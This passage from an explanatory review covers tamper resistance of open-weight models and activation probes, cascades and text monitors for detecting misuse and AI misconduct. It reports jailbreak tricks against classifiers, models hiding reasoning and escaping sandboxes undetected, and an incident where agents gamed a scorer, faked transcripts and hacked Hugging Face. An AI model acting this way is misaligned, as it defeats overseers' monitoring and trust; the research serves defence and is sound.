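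### Which defences held in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because earlier papers had tested defences in ways too different to compare. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Two kinds were fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidental tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, including fine-tuning in other languages and jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompt tricks. The last altered the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing the weights.

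For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 training settings. They discarded any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth (from 50% to below 45%, for example), and recorded the most harmful result among the rest. Without this rule, a badly damaged model can look dangerous. One way of making Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state would be little help to a criminal.

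No defence held up against every attack, and every model's worst result was above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Some models already scored high before tampering, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.64. The five models with added defences did little better than the rest. The published version of TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because the defended model often ignored the required answer format, but it also got more questions wrong. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to tamper with.

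Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and no defence resisted all the attacks. An earlier workshop version of *TamperBench* had described a defence called Triplet as often the most robust, so their assessment of existing defences became more negative.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful examples in the data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though on another model the score fell only to 0.41. The attack resembles a user fine-tuning a model on a large dataset without noticing that it contains a few bad examples. Existing defences may therefore be useful against such accidents even though they fail against determined attackers.

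### Measuring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench records how a model ends up. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also measure how long it holds out. They fine-tune a model on harmful data for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions it gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

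TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Their published scores are all below 1, which implies that the whole run counts as one unit of time. Take three imaginary models on that basis:

| Model | Safety during the attack | Capability | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out | 0.75 up to step 400, then 0.30 at step 500 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Gives way early | 0.75 at the start, 0.30 from step 100 onwards | 0.6 | 0.21 |
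| Ruined | 0.75 throughout | 0.2 | 0.15 |

For the model that holds out, the product is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for the first four-fifths of the run, then falls to 0.18 by the end. The average over the last fifth is 0.315, so the area is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.315 ≈ 0.42. Testing only before and after the attack would give the first two models identical results. The ruined model is the safest at the end but still scores lowest, because a low value for either factor makes the product low.

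TAR had the lowest TRI of the eleven real models, at 0.145. Its average safety during the attack was 0.917, which is suspiciously high because a model guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong. An error rate of 92% suggests that TAR often gave no usable answer. A model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended model from the same family scored 0.316, but with only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence, scored highest at 0.358.

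If an open-weight model works normally until someone fine-tunes it for harm and then stops working, it will have a low TRI, even though this is what its developer wanted. TamperBench handles this case better because it doesn't count an attack that destroys the model as a success.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

These defenses try to stop people from changing the weights, but users who run a model themselves may not need to change them, because they also control the text it starts from and the activations it computes. In the toy network, a defender could raise w from 4 to 40, and the fine-tuning attack would then need 14 steps instead of four. That would not stop someone who subtracts 1 from A while the network runs, because 40 times zero is zero.

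*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested this weakness in 2026 on three open-weight models. One had learned safe behaviour from the start of pretraining, and another had a self-destructive safeguard. The attacks either manipulated the model's prompts and the beginnings of its answers or suppressed its internal representation of refusal. Both kinds of attack require far fewer resources than fine-tuning. They substantially increased harmful answers, even in models whose safeguards were designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The paper therefore recommends that developers test models against attacks on prompts, representations and weights before release.

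Attacks that leave the weights unchanged don't always do more damage than fine-tuning. The only such attack in TamperBench did comparatively little damage to models with seven or eight billion parameters. These attacks mainly suppress refusals, which exposes whatever the model knows, so they expose less if the relevant knowledge was left out of pretraining.

### Whether lasting resistance is possible

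Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether a defence can make this hard enough to provide useful protection.

The cost of computing power is unlikely to stop attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence forced an attacker to take a hundred times as many steps, the cost would still be only a few thousand dollars. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that a lack of good training data will hold attackers back. Creating the WMDP questions and their associated documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data has to be for an attack to work.

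When the study came out, co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstated the results, since the models did learn something from fine-tuning. In autumn 2026 the first author, O'Brien (2026), wrote on LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have "painted a too rosy picture". In 2025 he had reasoned that a model that has to look up dangerous information gives an attacker little help, because the attacker could look it up too. A year later, AI agents were speeding up his programming enormously even though he already knew how to program, and he no longer found that argument convincing.

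He also expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. A commenter on his original announcement of the study had similarly worried that a clever enough model could work out dangerous methods from general physics and chemistry, which no developer would want to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But the largest models it tested had about seven billion parameters, and it warns that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

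More optimistic researchers can point out that the field has tried only a few of the obvious ideas. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could patch particular weaknesses in TAR after finding them. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, running resistance training for longer or during pretraining, and studying how models that lack knowledge differ internally from models that only suppress it. They also acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits. The evidence so far supports the pessimists on refusals, because tampering overcame them in every model in TamperBench. The question is more open for missing knowledge, since no one has published a comparable test on a large, capable model.

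### What partial resistance buys

A safeguard that lasts for a few hundred fine-tuning steps can survive a good deal of ordinary fine-tuning, and it stops people who wouldn't put much effort into removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. Such a safeguard would also make a little more work for someone who stole a closed model's weights.

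These safeguards help less than the effort needed for one attack suggests, because once one person succeeds, they can upload the modified model for everyone else to download. Hosting sites must recognise such copies before they can remove them. Researchers are developing watermarks built into the weights and tests that show whether one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues report that platforms still struggle to find models that break their rules.

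Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, researchers recommend doing it in stages. A developer could first give access to a small group, or keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest, and watch for misuse before publishing everything. Withholding part of the model is not yet reliable, because attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing piece. The developer can also test its safeguards by trying to remove them before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this, through adversarial fine-tuning.

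## Monitoring activations for misuse

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can read the activations on every request and step in when they indicate misuse. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up this safeguard. In the toy network, monitoring only required looking at A, which had one known meaning. In a real model, the same information is usually spread over thousands of numbers, which a probe has to combine.

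### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is its bias. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A p close to 1 indicates harm. Developers build and use such a probe in six steps:

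1. They collect requests and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on these requests and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. They fit w and b so that harmful examples get a high p and harmless ones a low p. The model's own weights stay as they are.
4. When a new request arrives, the probe computes z for every token.
5. It combines these scores into one, for instance by averaging them.
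6. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, which the developers chose using examples they had kept out of the fitting.

Suppose the layer has three activations, and the training data is one harmful token with activations (2, 0, 1) and one harmless token with (0, 2, 1). Fitting starts with w and b at zero, so both tokens get p = 0.5. With the usual measure of error and a step size of 1, each training step adds (label − p) × x to w for every example, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The harmful token adds 0.5 × (2, 0, 1), and the harmless one subtracts 0.5 × (0, 2, 1). After one step, w = (1, −1, 0), and b is still zero because its two changes, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel. The harmful token has z = 2 and p = 0.88, and the harmless one has z = −2 and p = 0.12. The third activation gets no weight because it was the same for both tokens.

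A new request has four tokens, with activations (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). Their scores are 0, 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.25, so p = 0.78. The request would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

A probe is fitted to whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If every harmful example mentions malware and no harmless one does, the probe may detect the subject instead of the intention. A probe also works only with the model that produced its training data. Swapping units A and B in the toy network, along with their weights, would leave every output unchanged but would ruin a probe that read the first unit. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates* (2026), earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates, so a developer has reason to retest them after each update.

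### What a probe costs to run

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed to write its answer, while the classifier has to process the whole conversation itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

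Besides adding computation, a probe can slow the serving system, which may have to wait for the probe's scores. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. They served Beam on four accelerators and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth accelerator cut the loss in output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

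*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token appears, but it adds delay, and the operator has to decide whether to release or block the answer if the probe fails to respond in time. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but some harmful text may go out before the alarm.

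### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's input, before the model answers. Attackers and defenders often ask for similar things, so the harmless examples included "hard negatives", such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

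Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, although Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The long prompts used for testing surrounded requests with entire code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts.

The probe from the example above would fail in the same way. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a prompt ask for malware and score 2 each, and the other 990 are ordinary code and score −2 each. The average is −1.96, so p is only 0.12. Using the highest single score instead would catch the attack, but one stray high-scoring token could set off a false alarm, and a million-token prompt has many chances to contain one. A compromise is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The malware request still gets 2 and p = 0.88, but a single stray token surrounded by ordinary code gets (2 − 9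 × 2) ÷ 10 = −1.6 and p = 0.17.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs along these lines. All of them first pass the activations through a small neural network:

- An attention probe, an existing design, takes a weighted average in which the probe computes from the activations how much each token counts.
- MultiMax scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score for each and adds them. It missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A version that scored tokens in 20 ways flagged 82% of them.
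- The design they selected for further tests combines the attention probe with ten-token windows.
- AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keep the best, generated about 2,500 further designs. The two they examined most closely had both arrived at something like MultiMax.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
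|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

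Training on long prompts also solved the problem of length, but made training 22 times as expensive. Better designs got most of the benefit without that cost.

The selected probe handled long inputs better than multi-turn or disguised attacks. It missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. It missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a natural part of a story. Kramár and colleagues call the disguised set "adaptive", but the final version used a single rewrite without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker might evade detection more often.

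The paper's main results suggest that the best probes came close to classifiers that are much more expensive to run. The best probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The differences are small and the margins of error wide, but these results don't support the paper's claim that one of its probes outperformed every language model tested. Google used the findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

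### Cascades

A developer can get much of the accuracy of an expensive classifier by using it only where the probe finds something suspicious. In a two-stage cascade, the probe checks every exchange and passes a share f of them to the classifier. The average cost per exchange is

C = c_probe + f × c_classifier

Suppose the classifier uses 100 units of compute per exchange, the probe uses 0.01, and the probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The cascade then uses 0.01 + 0.055 × 100 = 5.51 units per exchange on average, about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The classifier accounts for almost all of that, so reducing the probe's compute further would save very little, while halving the share of exchanges it passes on would nearly halve the total.

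Before they turned to probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage was a small language model. This model used a third as much compute as the classifier and passed on 10% of the traffic, for a total of 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 units. Their probe later passed on 5.5%. The formula predicts a reduction of 43.3 ÷ 5.51, or about eightfold, which matches the reduction they report.

In this arrangement, the classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set a low threshold for the probe and accept many false alarms from it, since each uses only a little computing power and the user never notices.

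Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Their cascade accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and refers only those in between to a language model. Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were again wide. Referring more than the best-performing share of prompts made the results worse.

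Other companies use similar arrangements. OpenAI runs two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It also monitors its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of that system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and, eventually, people.

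### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade protects against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers could evade them by scattering a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and having the model reassemble it. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own.

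Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the system used 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers first tried the cascade with a small language model and then one with a probe. Anthropic had some reason to expect the probe to work, because it had found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, with almost no extra compute.

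The new probe reads all the layers of the model and produces a score for every token, so it can interrupt an answer at any point. This makes isolated spikes a problem, because one wrong score could end a harmless conversation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the last 16 tokens. When the probe is in use, they replace this with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

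new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

With α = 0.5, for example, a score of 2 after an average of −2 raises the average only to 0. If the next two tokens also score 2, it rises to 1 and then 1.5.

Labels cause another difficulty. Each training exchange has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly ordinary greeting. If a harmful and a harmless exchange both begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 on those words, although there is nothing wrong with them. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the error at each position t according to the smoothed score z̄ there:

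weight_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all positions)

If three positions have smoothed scores of −2, −2 and 2, their weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, if it gives a later position a high score. In a harmless exchange, the weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm would be most likely. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe did best with both smoothing and weighting, and worst with neither.

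When the probe's score crosses its threshold, the cascade runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A strong probe score can outweigh a contrary classifier score. For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 combine to give 0.75, while a probe score of 1 with the same classifier score gives −0.35. The combination worked better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other. The probe alone performed nearly as well as the Haiku-based classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

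| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

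Anthropic measured the probe cascade's refusal rate by running it in the background for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, and that refusals fell by 87% from the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers in 2025. Compared with the first row of the table, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate systems without a probe refused slightly less often than the cascade, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little extra computing.

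The evidence that the probe cascade is robust is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. A serious weakness is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as an unprotected model would. No attack managed all eight. But a system exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, which used a small language model, would have had nearly an even chance of showing at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The paid red-teaming programme also found no attack that covered all the questions for that earlier cascade, but experts working outside the programme did. The same could happen with the probe cascade.

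### Catching misuse partway through a session

An AI agent may work for hours on a long series of commands, most of them harmless. If an alarm covers the whole session, the operator can't tell which step to block. Alfano and colleagues therefore divided more than 50,000 training conversations into about a million labelled chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. A language model labelled the chunks by working through a fixed set of questions about the company's policy, and left unclear ones unlabelled.

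The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on what happened earlier in the session. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The two were much closer at detecting whether a session contained any harm, with the probe scoring 94.1% and the Kimi K3 monitor 92.6%.

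Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per session instead of labels for individual chunks. This version detected harmful sessions slightly better but was much worse at locating the harmful part. Even the main probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful chunk in 28% of the harmful sessions, and it raised no alarm in another 6%. A late alarm can still prevent the rest of an attack, but not damage already done, such as the deletion of a database.

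The company also replayed attacks that Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan, had used successfully against Beam. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful behaviours with at least one successful attack fell from 77 to 16, out of 88 kinds tested. Shade had designed these attacks without the probe in place, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker could do after learning which prompts trigger the probe. Adaptive attackers, who keep changing their prompts until one gets through, still defeat some probes.

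### Why most alarms can be false

Because misuse is rare, monitoring live traffic has the same problem as screening training data for poison: false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless exchanges will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, if h is the harmful share of the traffic, r the share of harmful exchanges caught and f the false positive rate, then

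share of alarms that are correct = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% still leaves 500 false alarms, and only about 15% of all alarms are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

A second stage reduces false alarms as well as cost. If a classifier examines the 10,089 flagged exchanges and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, 81 correct flags and 200 false alarms remain, so 29% of the remaining flags are correct. The real improvement may be smaller, because harmless exchanges that mislead the probe may be more likely than other harmless exchanges to mislead the classifier.

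How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. A developer can tolerate 10,000 unnecessary checks by a classifier, but would not want to ban 10,000 innocent customers.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. For example, suppose a probe scores 100 harmless and ten harmful requests. Ten of the harmless requests score highest, the harmful ones come next, and the other 90 harmless ones score lowest. Each harmful request scores higher than 90 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.9. But any threshold that allows at most five false alarms misses all the harmful requests.

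*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a paper from Alibaba Cloud, found that monitors with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. Monitors that combined a probe with information from the text reached an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 at predicting refusals. When thresholds were set to keep false alarms below 5%, they caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals. In another test, an agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them at least once.

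That test grouped ten attempts at the same task, because a user whose agent is interrupted on any of them has experienced a false alarm. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Alfano and colleagues based their threshold on whole sessions for the same reason.

A developer also needs enough harmless data to set a threshold. Suppose it scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. The actual false alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases score below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To keep that probability below 5%, m must be at least 59. Gao's fourth test had only 23 harmless cases, so there was no basis for setting a threshold. By the same reasoning, a false alarm rate of 0.05%, like the one Anthropic reports,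 requires about 6,000 cases. A large company can easily collect that many, but a small one that monitors a specialised agent may not be able to.

Even a threshold set with enough data is reliable only for traffic similar to that data. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments, and 19% of harmless sessions supplied by Gray Swan, though that last sample was small. A company that adopts somebody else's threshold could therefore see several times as many false alarms as it expects, and would do better to set its own using recent traffic.

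## Compared with filters and text monitors

When somebody asks a model for malware or a nerve agent, the text usually contains all the evidence, and a probe's main advantage is that it needs less computing than a second model. Activations matter more when the model itself may mislead the people it works for, because the text may then leave out the crucial fact. The argument for reading them has three premises:

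1. A model may compute something relevant to safety without writing it down.
2. Its activations carry a trace of this that a monitor can read.
3. The trace stays reliable in situations that the monitor's training examples did not cover.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A monitor can search a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, called this a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile and that developers' decisions could destroy it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors reading the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a larger model with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer.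 The paper found the smaller model easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

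In one test, AISI gave models maths problems to solve without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed six minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they still found this hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told.

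In another of the tests, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. It read only the models' actions, so the result is weak evidence about monitors that also read their reasoning.

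The developers report the same trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

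A model that can work through a 40-minute maths problem silently could presumably also plan something harmful silently, but solving maths problems is not evidence that it does. Anthropic found a more direct case while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so the pair succeeds only if the description preserves the information. For Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested and did not say so. Other methods supported this reading.

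### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the events. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. They had a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying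 to trick the scorer, the program that marks their work, into accepting it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined.

The investigators worked mostly from text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and the message board. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and, according to METR (2026), provided a more comprehensive set in mid-August to address gaps the investigators had pointed out. Some of this evidence was unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to edit, fake or delete them. They developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. Redwood Research reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were faked in places, always on a small scale. More skilful fakes could have escaped notice.

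Apparently nobody examined the activations. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its researchers no longer had access to it. Without the model, nobody could recompute its activations from the transcripts.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was not running on these evaluations, so the incident does not show that monitoring fails. A physicist whom Henry heard speak had drawn that conclusion about both monitoring and containment. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, but the agents' writing was informative enough for outsiders to reconstruct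 much of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning and of the tools they use.

The incident therefore supports switching on text monitors more than replacing them. The faked transcripts do show one weakness, which is that an agent that can edit its own record can mislead anyone who reads it later. A probe that runs on the server has already scored the original tokens by then, but it is unknown whether it would have detected the faking.

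The agents that broke into Hugging Face may also have altered model files that other people download. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which would have given them little reason to change the models, but they could still have done so. Where publishers had signed digests of their files before the break-in, checking the files against those digests would show whether they are intact.

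### Probes trained on falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test so far of whether activations reveal a model's own misconduct. Its probes were trained to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes although it believes they are false. The paper counts a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when given no reason to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it in training. This definition excludes misleading statements that are true.

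Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations include a falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a question added at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?". Replying "No" after an honest answer is a falsehood, as is replying "Yes" after a deceptive one. Because the conversation itself determines what is true, the same examples can train probes for any model. Most of the other conversations come from games of deception, from instructions or pressure to lie, and from models continuing a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that most of the material is artificial and that only 5.5% of it includes written reasoning.

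To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They fill in "No" and then "Yes" as the reply, and subtract the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". Suppose an honest agent is working on a file about fraud, and the talk of deception raises the probe's scores to 1.0 for "No" and 2.5 for "Yes". Another agent has just sabotaged an accounting task that doesn't mention deception, and it scores 0.5 for "No" and −1.5 for "Yes". The honest agent looks worse on the "No" score alone, but subtracting gives −1.5 for the honest agent and 2.0 for the saboteur, which ranks them correctly.

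In the sabotage tests, agents received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do something harmful on the side. The tests covered 700 runs in one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, and 3,140 in another, BashArena. The text monitors were language models that read everything the agent did, but not its reasoning or the secret instruction. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors.

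Small AUROC gaps like these can hide large differences in how much sabotage is caught at a usable threshold. When both were set to flag 1% of harmless steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The best probe was also ahead on the two other large models tested. It needed far less computing power than the text monitors, and performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

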